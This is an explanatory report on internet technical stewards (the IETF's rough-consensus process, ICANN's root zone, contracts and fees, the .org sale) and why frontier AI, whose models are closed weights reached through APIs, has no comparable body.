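# Why frontier AI has no technical steward like the IETF or ICANN

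## What is a technical steward?

A technical steward is a body that maintains a field's shared technical rules or records, and that people follow mainly without legal compulsion. The internet has several. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes most of the rules that computers on different networks use to exchange data, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the names and numbers that those computers use to find one another. Networks worldwide rely on their work, although neither body can make laws or send inspectors.

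Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has no counterpart to the IETF or ICANN. A handful of companies build these models by methods they largely keep to themselves. They share no technical rulebook for building or testing the models, and no outside body keeps a record that every company needs to operate.

### The internet's stewards

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, whose owners use different equipment and have mostly never dealt with each other. Data can cross from one network to the next because all of them use the same protocols, which are published rules for how systems format and exchange data. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) recounts how ARPANET, the US Department of Defense research network from which the internet grew, first ran on a protocol that assumed a single uniform network.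 That protocol could not accommodate radio and satellite links, which differed in their delays, failures and packet sizes (packets are the small units into which computers split data for sending). Engineers solved the problem with two new protocols. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each packet an address and directs it from network to network. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) makes the sender resend anything that goes missing and puts the data back in order at the other end. ARPANET switched permanently to the two protocols on 1 January 1983.

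The IETF, founded in 1986, came out of the same community of researchers and now maintains TCP, IP and most of the other protocols in daily use. Its working groups do most of the work on mailing lists. Anyone may write a first draft on any topic they think relevant. If a group takes up the draft, its participants revise it and decide by rough consensus, which requires them to address objections but not to reach unanimity or hold a vote. A draft that also satisfies the appointed technical leadership and the wider IETF is published as a numbered document called an RFC (Request for Comments), a name the ARPANET researchers chose because it sounded informal. By the IETF's own count, more than 7,000 people take part each year, and 1,000 to 1,500 typically attend each of its three annual meetings in person.

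ICANN is a non-profit corporation formed in 1998. It describes its task as coordinating three sets of unique identifiers: domain names such as wikipedia.org, the numerical IP addresses that packets carry, and protocol parameters, which are numbers that software uses as labels (443, for instance, marks encrypted web traffic). Each identifier must be unique because if two machines had the same address, a sender could not know which would receive the data. The first duty in ICANN's bylaws, under *Article 1 Mission, Commitments and Core Values*, concerns the root zone, the single top-level list from which computers look up every internet domain name. Separate organisations, many under contract to ICANN, keep the list of names under each ending, such as .com.

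Five regional internet registries distribute IP addresses and coordinate through the Number Resource Organization (NRO). NRO's *Regional Internet Registries* lists them with their founding years: RIPE NCC (1992) for Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia; APNIC (1993) for the Asia-Pacific; ARIN (1997) for the United States, Canada and many Caribbean and North Atlantic islands; LACNIC (2002) for Latin America and the Caribbean; and AFRINIC (2005) for Africa. All five are non-profit membership associations. According to NRO's *The Internet Registry System*, an organisation under contract to ICANN allocates large blocks of addresses to the registries, which pass smaller blocks to members that can justify the need. Those members, often internet providers, use the addresses for their own equipment or their customers'. According to APNIC's *History of the Regional Internet Registries*,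 the IETF recommended this regional division in 1992, when it had become clear that one central office could not keep up with demand.

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, points out that none of these bodies runs the internet and that each has a narrow role inside a wider system. For example, an IETF working group can redesign the format of an address and a regional registry assigns addresses, but neither has a say in the other's work.

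### Four features

A technical steward maintains something shared, works in public, lets outsiders take part, and gets others to follow its decisions mostly without legal force. The term is not an official title, but Bucknall and colleagues speak of the IETF's stewardship of internet protocols, and the IETF, ICANN and the registries have enough in common to support this definition.

A technical steward may keep a set of rules or a set of records. Two protocols for the same job may exist side by side for years, and a programmer can support both. But there can be only one record of who holds which address, since a second list with different entries would defeat the purpose of the first. In either case, a steward stays responsible for what it publishes, so an expert panel that issues a useful report and then disbands is not a steward. Under a principle the IETF calls protocol ownership, it accepts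 responsibility for every aspect of a protocol it takes on, including parts that hardly anyone uses, and leaves other protocols alone.

Public work means that anyone can read both the result and the argument that led to it. The IETF puts its documents, working-group mailing lists, attendance lists and minutes online, and the regional registries publicly archive their policy discussions. A programmer wondering why a standard has an odd limit can often find the message proposing it and the replies from people who disliked it.

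Openness to outsiders requires more than publication, since a company might publish the full specification of its own plug and still decide alone on every change. The IETF has no members, charges only for registration at its meetings, and treats participants as individuals even when an employer pays for their time. ICANN lets almost anyone join most of its volunteer working groups. Members of the regional registries elect the board, but non-members can propose or object to address policies and have an equal voice in the discussion. It is less certain how open these bodies are in practice. The IETF works solely in English, and people who are paid for their time on its mailing lists will generally get further than those who participate in their spare time. Bucknall and colleagues themselves say it is disputed whether the IETF's formal mechanisms produce real openness. A technical steward should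 therefore give outsiders a usable way to take part, but it need not give them equal influence.

A steward differs from a regulator in lacking legal force. A national aviation authority also maintains shared rules and a shared register, often publishes drafts, and may take public comments, but an airline that ignores it loses the right to fly. A company that ignores an IETF standard faces no such penalty, though its product will have trouble working with everyone else's. ICANN is a partial exception because its contracts with the organizations that manage domain names are legally binding. However, these are private agreements, and ICANN has no statutory power over the billions of people who look up names through the system. The definition includes the word "mostly" because a test that allowed no legal element would exclude ICANN, one of the two bodies in this report's comparison.

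### What a frontier AI company makes and sells

A frontier AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. When a user types a question, software converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. It picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. But the weights have no labels, and even the engineers who produced them can tell only a little about what the model will do from inspecting them.

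Training produces a model's weights; nobody writes them by hand. It starts with roughly random numbers and a large amount of text. The training program takes a passage, has the model assign a probability *p* to the fragment that actually came next, and scores the error as −log *p*. This score is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* falls towards zero. The program then calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the error, adjusts all the weights slightly, and moves on to more text. After a vast number of these steps, the model predicts text well, which requires it to have learned a lot about grammar, facts and computer code. Later stages adjust the weights in the same way but use other signals, such as people's ratings of answers or tasks whose results a computer can check.

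Training therefore needs data, computing power and methods. The data includes text, images, code and practice tasks. The computing power comes from thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The methods are harder to describe because they consist of many choices, such as how to filter the data, how to arrange the calculation, how fast to change the weights and which tasks to set in the later stages. A competitor can buy chips, given enough money, and can collect much of the same public text, but the methods are largely know-how that the leading developers rarely publish in full.

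These companies mostly sell access to their models. A person can use a model through an app such as ChatGPT. A programmer can write software that sends requests to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and usually pays by the amount of text sent and received. In both cases the company runs the model on servers it owns or rents and sends back only the answer, so the weights stay on those servers. The exceptions are open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, though their training data and methods may remain secret. Some companies offer both kinds of model. OpenAI, for example, keeps its leading models closed but has also released open-weight ones.

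*Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the small number of firms whose proprietary models dominate. It contrasts these models with the open, widely shared standards, above all TCP/IP, that fill the same role in the internet. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts Meta among the leading firms too, and describes the United States and China as the two leading countries. The ranking changes from month to month, but the number of contenders stays small. Komaitis adds that a few companies hold much of the computing power, capital and expertise, as well as the most advanced systems, so governments may come to depend on these firms for the evidence needed to regulate them.

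### Copying a protocol, querying a model

The IETF's product and an AI company's product differ most in what an outsider can do with them. Somebody who reads the specification of TCP learns how the information at the head of each packet is laid out, which three messages open a connection, and what a machine should do when no acknowledgement arrives. By design, that is enough for an outsider to write a working version from scratch, without asking permission, and test it against other people's versions. If the two exchange data correctly, the newcomer's program is as much a part of the internet as anyone's.

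Access to a model through an interface gives a different kind of knowledge, about how the model behaves. A tester can send a hundred thousand questions, count the correct answers, note which requests the model refuses and look for wordings that get round the refusals. The findings cover only the questions asked, and they describe the model only as it was when tested, since the company can replace it behind the same interface. A competitor can go further and train its own model on the collected answers, a technique called distillation, which can reproduce a good part of the original's ability. The competitor still needs its own chips and training run, and the new model imitates only the behaviour sampled. The competitor does not get the original weights, a list of the data or an account of the methods that produced them.

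Open-weight models fall in between. Anyone with the hardware can copy such a model exactly, run it, measure its internals and alter it, none of which a customer of a closed model can do. But they can't work out the training recipe from the file, although a skilled person may guess parts of it.

Published protocols do exist at the edges of frontier AI. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024. It gives AI agents (AI systems that act through software tools over many steps) a single format for connecting to those tools. A programmer can copy it as freely as TCP. It does not cover how a company trains a model or decides that the model is safe to release.

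### Who might fill the role

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 21 September 2026), 22 political leaders asked governments and regional organisations to develop and coordinate common standards for frontier AI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which nine states and nine companies signed on 9 November, commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by common technical standards. Neither document specifies which body would write those standards and keep them up to date.

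Four kinds of body are plausible candidates. AI safety institutes are government-backed organisations that test advanced models and study their risks. Komaitis looks to their emerging network for the independent expertise that governments lack. Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), adopt standards through set procedures and, mostly, national delegations. They have long experience of this work and already have committees on AI. The AI companies have the models and most of the know-how. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes it as a self-regulatory organisation modelled on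 the one that oversees American brokers. Open research communities are loose groups of researchers and programmers who build tests, tools and open-weight models in public. They work most like the people who started the IETF, but they have the least access to the models that the leading companies keep closed.

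## Why do people follow IETF standards that nobody enforces?

Phone makers follow the TCP specification mainly because nobody would buy a phone that could not exchange data with everyone else's machines. The makers' engineers could also read and criticise the specification before it was published, which gives them some reason to trust it. Buyers put much less pressure on a company to adopt a standard that mostly benefits other people, and some such standards have taken decades to spread.

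### From draft to standard

*The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) set out the IETF's basic procedure, and *Standards Track Maturity Levels* (Housley, 2011) revised the conditions for the highest grade of standard. A working group is now merging these documents and several others into one text that describes the process already in use. Salz and Bradner published a version in May (*The Internet Standards Process*, 2026), and a later version was still awaiting the group's final comments in July (IETF, *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*). After a participant, Dan Bernstein, noticed that the editors had added clarifications with no basis in the older documents, the editors removed them in June (Salz and Bradner, *2026bis update*, 2026).

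Suppose an engineer has invented a new way to send live video. She first posts an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing that expires after six months unless she updates it. She then looks for a working group to adopt it. If one does, she remains a named author while the group revises the draft. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022), which analysed IETF records from 2000 to 2019, reports that working groups adopt about 20% of drafts and that about 75% of those become RFCs, so roughly 15 drafts in 100 become RFCs by this route.

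The group decides by rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes this as a search for objections that nobody has answered. Resnick suggests that the chair ask who cannot live with format A, and why, because asking whether everyone is happy with it will bring a string of complaints, as will asking the same about format B. The group then examines the reasons and may find a serious flaw and change the design, or agree that the flaw is real but decide that the drawbacks of fixing it are too great. The consensus is only rough because somebody may still be unhappy, but the chair has to give that person a reasoned explanation.

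At IETF meetings, the chair sometimes asks the supporters of each option to hum. The volume gives a rough idea of which option the room prefers, and so which to discuss first, without producing a count that people might mistake for a vote. The IETF could hardly hold a proper vote, since it has no members and therefore no list of voters. Participants are supposed to make final decisions on the mailing list.

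Resnick tests the idea of rough consensus on two extreme cases. In the first, a hundred people want to publish a protocol and about five object that it will clog networks because it has no way of slowing down. If nobody answers their objection, the group has no consensus, however many supporters write in. In the second, a handful of experts settle on a well-known algorithm after hearing out a colleague who prefers his own. He then recruits a hundred people, mostly from his company, to send messages in his favour. If the chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply, the chair may still declare rough consensus for the well-known algorithm.

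Chairs do not always meet this standard. Resnick wrote the document because he saw more and more chairs treating hums as votes, and majorities winning without anyone examining the minority's concerns. He adds that many chairs have little experience leading large groups of volunteers.

When the working group has finished, it sends the draft to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which must approve every standard. The IESG consists mostly of area directors, who oversee the working groups in fields such as routing or security. Area directors make up less than 1% of active participants, according to *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023). The IESG announces a Last Call, during which anyone may comment for at least two weeks, or at least four if the draft did not come from a working group. If the IESG is then satisfied with the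 technical quality and sees consensus, the draft becomes an RFC with the status of Proposed Standard.

Our engineer may have reached this point without any working software. Under the rules in Salz and Bradner, a Proposed Standard usually doesn't need an implementation (a program or device that follows the specification), although having one helps. The IESG can require one if the proposal would affect the internet's core protocols. Companies may build a Proposed Standard into their products straight away.

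The top grade, Internet Standard, has stricter conditions and a wait of at least six months. According to Housley, the specification must have at least two independent implementations that work together, and these must be widely deployed and running successfully. It must also be free of errors known to stop new products from working with existing ones, and of unused features that make it much harder to implement. If a patent covers the technology, at least two parties must have separately gone through the licensing process. The IESG then holds another Last Call of at least four weeks.

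Requiring two implementations tests the document as well as the design. If two teams work separately from the same text and their products exchange data correctly, the text probably contains what a third team would need. At this stage the IETF requires working code, in keeping with its creed, which the computer scientist David Clark summed up in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code".

Anyone who thinks a working group ignored their view or made a technical mistake can appeal to the chair, then to the area director, then to the whole IESG. The final appeal in technical disputes goes to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a senior body that also sets long-term technical direction. An appeal must begin within two months of the decision. It can stop or change a document, but even the IAB cannot make a company use the result.

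### Who chooses the leaders

The IESG can refuse a document that a working group has spent years on, so it matters who appoints its members. Bucknall and colleagues describe how a random draw each year picks ten contributors to form a nominating committee, which fills posts on the IESG, the IAB and the board of the company that handles the IETF's administration. People can qualify for the draw by, for example, attending three of the past five meetings. Most leaders serve two-year terms. If 20 people who qualify for the draw sign a petition, another randomly drawn committee considers whether to remove a leader early, which takes a three-quarters majority.

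A company that wants to influence appointments can't know whom to lobby until the draw, and a new committee takes over the following year. But it can improve its chances of having an employee on the committee by paying more employees to attend meetings. The draw also covers only people who already take part, so it gives active contributors power over their leaders but gives none to the billions of people who just use the internet.

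### Why adoption sustains itself

A company that never joined an IETF mailing list might spend money to follow an IETF standard because of a network effect, not because the procedures were fair. Each user of a standard gains when another joins. Bucknall and colleagues treat this gain as proportional to the number of existing users, which is enough for a simple model.

Let *a* be what a network gains from a protocol on its own, for instance by connecting its own offices. Let *b* be the extra gain from each other user, *n* the number of other users, and *c* the cost of adopting. The network comes out ahead if

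*a* + *b*·*n* > *c*, or equivalently *n* > (*c* − *a*)/*b*.

Suppose, for illustration, that adopting a protocol costs a network $12,000 and brings a benefit of $2,000, plus $50 for each network already using it. A newcomer breaks even when there are (12,000 − 2,000)/50, or 200, existing users. With 150, it gets $9,500 in benefits, for a net loss of $2,500. With 250, it gets $14,500, for a net gain of $2,500. Below 200, each network does better to wait, so the protocol may fail even though everyone would profit if they all adopted it together. Above 200, each network that joins makes joining more attractive to the rest, so adoption grows without enforcement.

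If free software cuts *c* to $7,000, the threshold falls to 100 users. A sponsor can also compensate the first users, who would otherwise lose money by joining, and a company may join early because it expects others to follow. Real network operators differ in their costs and care more about reaching some partners than others, so adoption is less abrupt than in the model. Those with the most to gain join first, which makes joining worthwhile for the next group.

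### How TCP/IP beat OSI

Many of TCP/IP's first users had to adopt it, because any computer on ARPANET that did not switch in 1983 lost its connection. Nobody could force the rest of the world's networks to switch, and there TCP/IP competed with a rival that had much stronger official support.

TCP/IP's rival was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of protocols from ISO and the body that is now the standards arm of the ITU. Its supporters included the European Community, national post and telephone administrations, and the computer makers IBM and DEC, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Delegations from national standards bodies spent years negotiating complete specifications before anyone had built the products. Satisfying competing interests made the specifications enormously complicated, so it was hard to produce two OSI systems that worked together. The engineers behind TCP/IP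 built and tested their protocols as they wrote them. The IETF's current rules for a Proposed Standard encourage this practice but do not usually require it.

In the model, OSI had a high *c* and a small *n*, while TCP/IP already had fast-growing use in universities and research laboratories. By the early 1990s, many of the ISO committees working on OSI were coordinating by email that ran over TCP/IP. After 1993, the rapid growth of the World Wide Web brought in so many new users that switching became practically impossible. The United States and the European Union let their OSI requirements fade. A few pieces of OSI survive, notably X.509, the format of the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

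Bucknall and colleagues credit both the IETF's way of working and TCP/IP's head start for the result, but it is impossible to tell from a single contest how much each contributed. TCP/IP would have had a strong advantage even with worse procedures, because it already had users. Still, OSI had the backing of governments and large manufacturers and never attracted enough users to compete.

### Standards that mainly protect other people

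TCP/IP is an interconnection standard, which products must share to work together. A network that adopts it gets most of the benefit itself. An externality standard limits harm to others, and each firm would rather its rivals bore the cost. The IETF publishes both kinds through the same procedure, but security standards, which often benefit others more than the adopter, have spread slowly. Bucknall and colleagues report the following adoption figures for three security standards and for IPv6, which is a somewhat different case.

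| Standard | What it does | Year of the IETF specification | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encrypts traffic between a browser and a website | 2000 | Half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default in 2017 |
| IPv6 | Replaces the older IPv4 and provides far more addresses | 1998 | Around 50% of internet users in 2026 |
| DNSSEC | Lets computers check that the records for a domain name are genuine | 2005 | Below 10% in 2026 |
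| RPKI | Lets networks check who may announce a route to a block of addresses | 2012 | Reached 50% coverage only recently |

HTTPS has the best-documented history. The web's original protocol, HTTP, sent everything unencrypted, so anyone along the route could read or change it. In the 1990s Netscape, which made an early web browser, developed a way to encrypt the connection. The IETF took this over and published it under the name TLS in 1999, then published the specification for using it with HTTP in 2000. For years, HTTPS was largely confined to payments, where the card industry's own rules required it. Other website owners had to buy a certificate and then complete a set-up that even knowledgeable people found too complicated. If they didn't, their visitors bore most of the risk.

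Waiting did not help because a website gains very little when another website adopts HTTPS. In the model, *b* is therefore close to zero and the threshold (*c* − *a*)/*b* grows without limit, so no number of earlier adopters is enough to persuade the next one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that encryption costs the owner of a small website $300, brings the owner $50 and is worth $1,000 to visitors. Encryption would make the owner and visitors $750 better off in total, but the owner would lose $250 and so does not adopt it.

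Bucknall and colleagues identify three changes that made HTTPS widespread. Let's Encrypt, a certificate service, began issuing free certificates and made them much easier to install, which cut *c*. Browser makers started warning people when a site was not secure, so an owner who did nothing now risked losing visitors. And the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. The changes came so close together that it's hard to say how much each achieved. None of them was a new IETF standard. Only the federal requirement had legal force, and it applied only to the government's own sites, but browser makers could put pressure on website owners in a way the IETF could not.

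DNSSEC and RPKI both need two groups to act. With DNSSEC, the owner of a domain name signs its records, and the computers that look up the name check the signature. Signing and checking are each of little use until the other is common. RPKI works similarly for the routes between networks. An address holder publishes a signed statement of which network may announce its addresses, and other networks can then reject false announcements. In both cases, early adopters do the work immediately but get most of the protection only if others follow.

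IPv6 has spread slowly for a different reason than standards that mainly protect other people. A machine that uses only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4, so early adopters have to keep both running. Adopters also gain few new contacts, because almost everyone is still reachable over IPv4. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the delay to these disadvantages. The network effect that helped TCP/IP defeat OSI now slows the replacement of IPv4, which is part of TCP/IP.

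### Who writes the standards

Some technology companies employ people to work on IETF standards full time. Critics call this corporate capture, meaning large firms steer an open body by supplying the people who do most of the writing. Bucknall and colleagues report that the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019.

Khare and colleagues mapped who replied to whom on the IETF's mailing lists and ranked people by how often they lay on the shortest chain of contacts between two others. The top 10% wrote 32% to 42% of drafts and, over the whole period from 2000, sent about 44% of the emails. These figures show a high concentration among individuals, but they don't measure concentration among companies, because they would be the same if every one of those people worked for a different company or for none.

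Their data on employers bear more directly on capture. Among the 915 most influential draft authors in 2015–2019, 342 (37%) belonged to just ten organisations. About 253 (28%) worked for four makers of network equipment: Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson and Juniper. Working groups were also more likely to adopt a draft if it had an author from Cisco, AT&T or Juniper, and less likely if it had one from China Mobile. The first three companies may have more influence, or they may employ experienced engineers who write better drafts. The statistical model behind this finding predicted which drafts would succeed only moderately well.

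Some evidence suggests that participation has widened. In 2000–2004, removing the most influential 5% of people would have shrunk the main network of contacts by more than half. By 2015–2019, it would have taken about 15%. Drafts with authors from more than one organisation rose from 772 to 3,083 between those two periods, and rivals such as Cisco and Huawei often wrote together. This makes it harder for one firm to get its way, though it does little for people outside the industry. Newcomers also take more years to reach the top 10% than they used to.

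The IETF's open procedures deal well with crude attempts at control, such as the hundred messages from recruited people in Resnick's example. They do much less to offset the advantage of participants who are paid for their time. Bucknall and colleagues also cite criticism that the confrontational style of discussion keeps non-profit organisations out.

In a June 2026 article in Techdirt's *Ietf stories*, Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, accused companies of trying to write their business models into IETF standards. One working group is designing signals that publishers could use to object to AI companies collecting their pages, and another is developing a way for websites to verify the identity of automated visitors. Noble accepts that such visitors can overload a site, but fears that site owners will use the new tools to block or charge researchers,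 archivists and small companies. The EFF is a party to this dispute, so its account of the companies' motives calls for some caution. But it also reports that it and its allies have successfully resisted some of the proposals they considered most dangerous, which suggests that an outside group with enough staff and patience can influence the outcome.

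## Where does ICANN's authority come from?

ICANN's authority comes from coordinating the root zone, the list that nearly every computer on the internet relies on to find names. A company that wants to run a domain ending therefore has to deal with ICANN, which uses this position to sign contracts with operators, charge them fees and, if necessary, replace them. The US government arranged for ICANN to have this role in 1998 and supervised it until 2016, whereas TCP/IP won its position in open competition.

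### Looking up one name

When someone types wikipedia.org into a browser, the browser needs the IP address of one of Wikipedia's servers. It sends the name to a resolver, a computer that looks up names and often belongs to the user's internet provider. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it works through the name from right to left. It queries a root server, one of the machines that publish the root zone, and gets back a list of the servers responsible for .org. It then queries one of those and gets back a list of the servers responsible for wikipedia.org. One of those servers supplies the IP address, which the resolver sends to the browser.

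The root zone lists the servers responsible for .org, and those servers list the ones responsible for each name ending in .org. Changing the root zone's entry for .org can therefore redirect all of those names, including wikipedia.org, even though the root zone has no entry for Wikipedia itself.

Suppose that a rival group publishes its own root zone, in which .org leads to different servers. Two friends whose internet providers use different roots click the same link. One reaches the encyclopedia, and the other reaches a shop or an error message. This conflict is central to the argument of the Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (RFC 2826, 2000). (DNS, the Domain Name System, is the whole arrangement of names and servers.) The DNS protocol gives resolvers no way to discover competing definitions and choose between them, so each resolver accepts the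 first matching answer it gets.

The Internet Architecture Board also considered whether two authorities could share a domain, with one assigning all names that have an odd number of characters and the other all names that have an even number. This would prevent clashes only because both had accepted a common rule, so they would in effect be running a single name space. Companies can still use private names on their own networks, provided they use the common root for public ones.

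### Why almost nobody leaves the common root

Leaving ICANN's root is technically easy because each resolver holds a short list of root-server addresses that its operator can replace. Some operators did. In a discussion on a network operators' mailing list, *RFC 2826 IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root*, one participant said the RFC should have had "political" in its title instead of "technical". A member of the board that wrote it replied that there had been no political discussions. The critic pointed out that rival roots such as ORSC, Pacific Root and Name.Space were already running and that the internet had not collapsed. Karl Auerbach, who sat on ICANN's board, used one of these rival roots.

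Bortzmeyer (2006), in *RFC 2826 : IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root*, also called the RFC very political. He noted that the DNS specifications arrange names in a tree but do not say whether there may be only one tree. The critics are right that the software permits several roots. A rival root causes little confusion as long as it copies every entry in the common root and adds only endings that nobody else uses. But if ICANN gives one of those endings to somebody else, the same name then has two owners. Technology alone can't prevent this, so people have to agree on which root to use.

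A network effect keeps operators on the common root. A shop whose name exists only in a rival root is out of reach for nearly all its customers. An internet provider that switches gains a few obscure names and risks complaints about broken links. Inertia also keeps operators there, because the lists of root-server addresses have no expiry date, and the Internet Architecture Board found that many were years out of date. A mass move would require a huge number of operators to edit their settings at about the same time.

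### Contracts and fees

Registries and registrars connect the root zone to the public. A registry keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .org, and a registrar such as GoDaddy sells those names to customers. ICANN has a contract with each registry and accredits each registrar, and registries have contracts with the registrars that sell their names. ICANN's December 2025 draft of the standard registry contract requires a registry to go through an accredited registrar even for names it registers for itself (ICANN, 2025).

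ICANN can end the contract of a registry or registrar that seriously breaks it. A registrar that loses its accreditation can no longer sell names under endings such as .org. A registry can lose the ending itself, because ICANN can assign it to another operator and have the root zone changed to match, and the names already registered survive the change. In 2003, .org passed from VeriSign to the Public Interest Registry (PIR) after ICANN held a competition. VeriSign was not being punished, but the handover showed that a registry can be replaced. This gives ICANN a stronger hold over registries than the IETF has over anyone who uses its protocols.

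ICANN's standard fees are small for each name but add up to a large income. ICANN (2025) gives the following rates.

| Who pays | What for | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Fixed fee | $6,437.50 a quarter |
| Registry | Each year of a registration, renewal or transfer | $0.2575 |
| Registrar | Accreditation | $4,000 a year |
| Registrar | Each year of a registration, renewal or transfer | $0.20 |
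| Registrars together | Charge divided among most of them | $3.8 million a year |

ICANN's *Finance and Planning Update* (2026) forecast no fee increase in the year to June 2027. At these rates, a registry with a million names, each registered or renewed for one year, pays $25,750 in four fixed fees and $257,500 in per-name charges. The registrars pay another $200,000 on the same names. ICANN receives $483,250 in total, or about 48 cents a name, excluding the registrars' accreditation fees and shared charge.

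ICANN asks registrars each year to approve the variable fees they pay, and Fessenden (2026) told them that the current fees had received the necessary approval. According to BTW Media, registries and registrars provide 98.1% of the $165.1 million that ICANN expects for its ordinary operations in the year from July 2026. This makes ICANN dependent on domain sales, though it does not give registries and registrars ownership or a general veto. After forecasting a deficit, ICANN cut staff in May 2024 and froze pay.

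### Where the chain is weak

Country-code domains such as .de and .ru mostly fall outside this system. Buyers of .co or .ai names don't pay ICANN's per-name fee, according to *ICANN to Increase Fee to $.20 on July 1*. Country-code operators together contribute only about $2.1 million a year to ICANN. Marby (2022), then ICANN's chief executive, described its work on these domains as mostly checking requests from authorised parties within the country concerned. ICANN can't threaten most of these operators with the loss of a commercial contract like PIR's.

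ICANN has even less authority over the five regional address registries. Three of them were already operating when ICANN began dealing with them in 1999. Each region makes its own policies, and all five must agree on a global policy before it goes to ICANN's board. The board can reject it, but BTW Media reports that a second rejection leads to mediation. The registries contribute $0.8 million a year to ICANN, which maintains the central address records for them under a service agreement in force since October 2016. ICANN can lose that contract, and the registries would then choose a new operator.

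### The US government's part

Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in many of these disputes, tells ICANN's history in *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025). In the early years, computer scientists managed the names and numbers informally. When the internet opened to business, they had to decide who could sell new domain endings and who had the better claim to a name. Mueller told Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, that the scientists had no mandate to make these decisions about markets and trademarks.

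The Clinton administration did not want national regulators or the ITU to take over internet governance. In a 1997 policy paper, it proposed governing the internet worldwide through contracts. It then left the internet community to form a suitable non-profit corporation. Jon Postel, the computer scientist who had led the informal system, assembled a board, somewhat secretly according to Mueller, and announced ICANN. The US Department of Commerce approved ICANN in 1998 but told it to create a membership that would help elect the board.

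ICANN resisted board elections, delaying them for three years and reducing the number of elected seats. Voters then chose several critics of ICANN, including Auerbach, but the rest of the board excluded them from decisions. ICANN eventually abolished the elections. Mueller had campaigned for the elections, so he is not neutral on this point, but the episode helps explain why the government kept control for much longer than planned.

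The US government supervised ICANN through a contract for the IANA (Internet Assigned Numbers Authority) functions, which consist of maintaining the central records of names, addresses and protocol parameters. ICANN did the work, and the Department of Commerce had to authorise changes to the root zone. Other governments asked why one state should supervise a body that claimed to represent everyone. They objected more strongly in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Mueller says US control of ICANN had no connection with that surveillance, though he thinks it was not entirely unfair to link the two politically.

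In 2014 the department announced it would give up its role. Opponents in Congress, led by Senator Ted Cruz, said President Obama was handing the internet to Russia and China. According to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, the administration took two years to overcome this opposition, partly by pointing to broad support among the people who ran and used the internet. The government let the contract end in 2016 on the condition that ICANN rewrite its bylaws so that others could hold it to account. ICANN's main constituencies can now act together as the Empowered Community, which can petition against a budget before it takes effect.

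ICANN's authority is therefore only partly voluntary. No law requires network operators to use the common root, but the US government chose who would coordinate it and stayed in charge for 18 years while the rest of the world came to depend on it. ICANN's contracts are also legally binding.

### The attempted sale of .org

ICANN used its contractual power most visibly when it rejected the sale of .org. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell its subsidiary PIR, which runs .org, to Ethos Capital, a private investment firm. Murphy (2020), in *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*, put the price at $1.13 billion. The sale would have turned PIR, whose domain is used by charities around the world, into a profit-making company with $360 million of debt.

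Under its contract, PIR needed ICANN's written consent to the sale, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April (*Approved Board Resolutions*, 2020). It said that the debt had no benefit for .org's users and might endanger the registry's finances. It also doubted that a company with duties to investors would serve those users as PIR had. Ethos replied that the refusal set a dangerous precedent for the industry. Vint Cerf, who co-designed TCP/IP, had also favoured the sale, as Botterman (2020) acknowledged in a letter to him after the decision.

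The board was under legal as well as public pressure. ICANN is a California non-profit, so the state's Attorney General supervises it. Two weeks before the vote, he wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" and promised to take whatever action was necessary to protect non-profit organisations. His letter may not have changed the outcome, since the board had been examining the sale for months and had received more than 30 letters about it. Still, an American official could press ICANN more than three years after federal supervision ended. Mueller treats the affair as evidence that ICANN still has problems with both its accountability and its place under US jurisdiction.

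### The request to disconnect Russia

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to impose sanctions through the domain name system. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*, he asked it to revoke .ru, .рф and .su, have security certificates issued within those domains withdrawn, and shut down the root servers in Russia.

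Marby refused on 2 March. He wrote that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions and that independent organisations operated the root servers. In a passage quoted by Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, he added that agreed policies did not let ICANN disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative. He said that acting on one country's request against another would do "devastating and permanent" damage to trust in the system.

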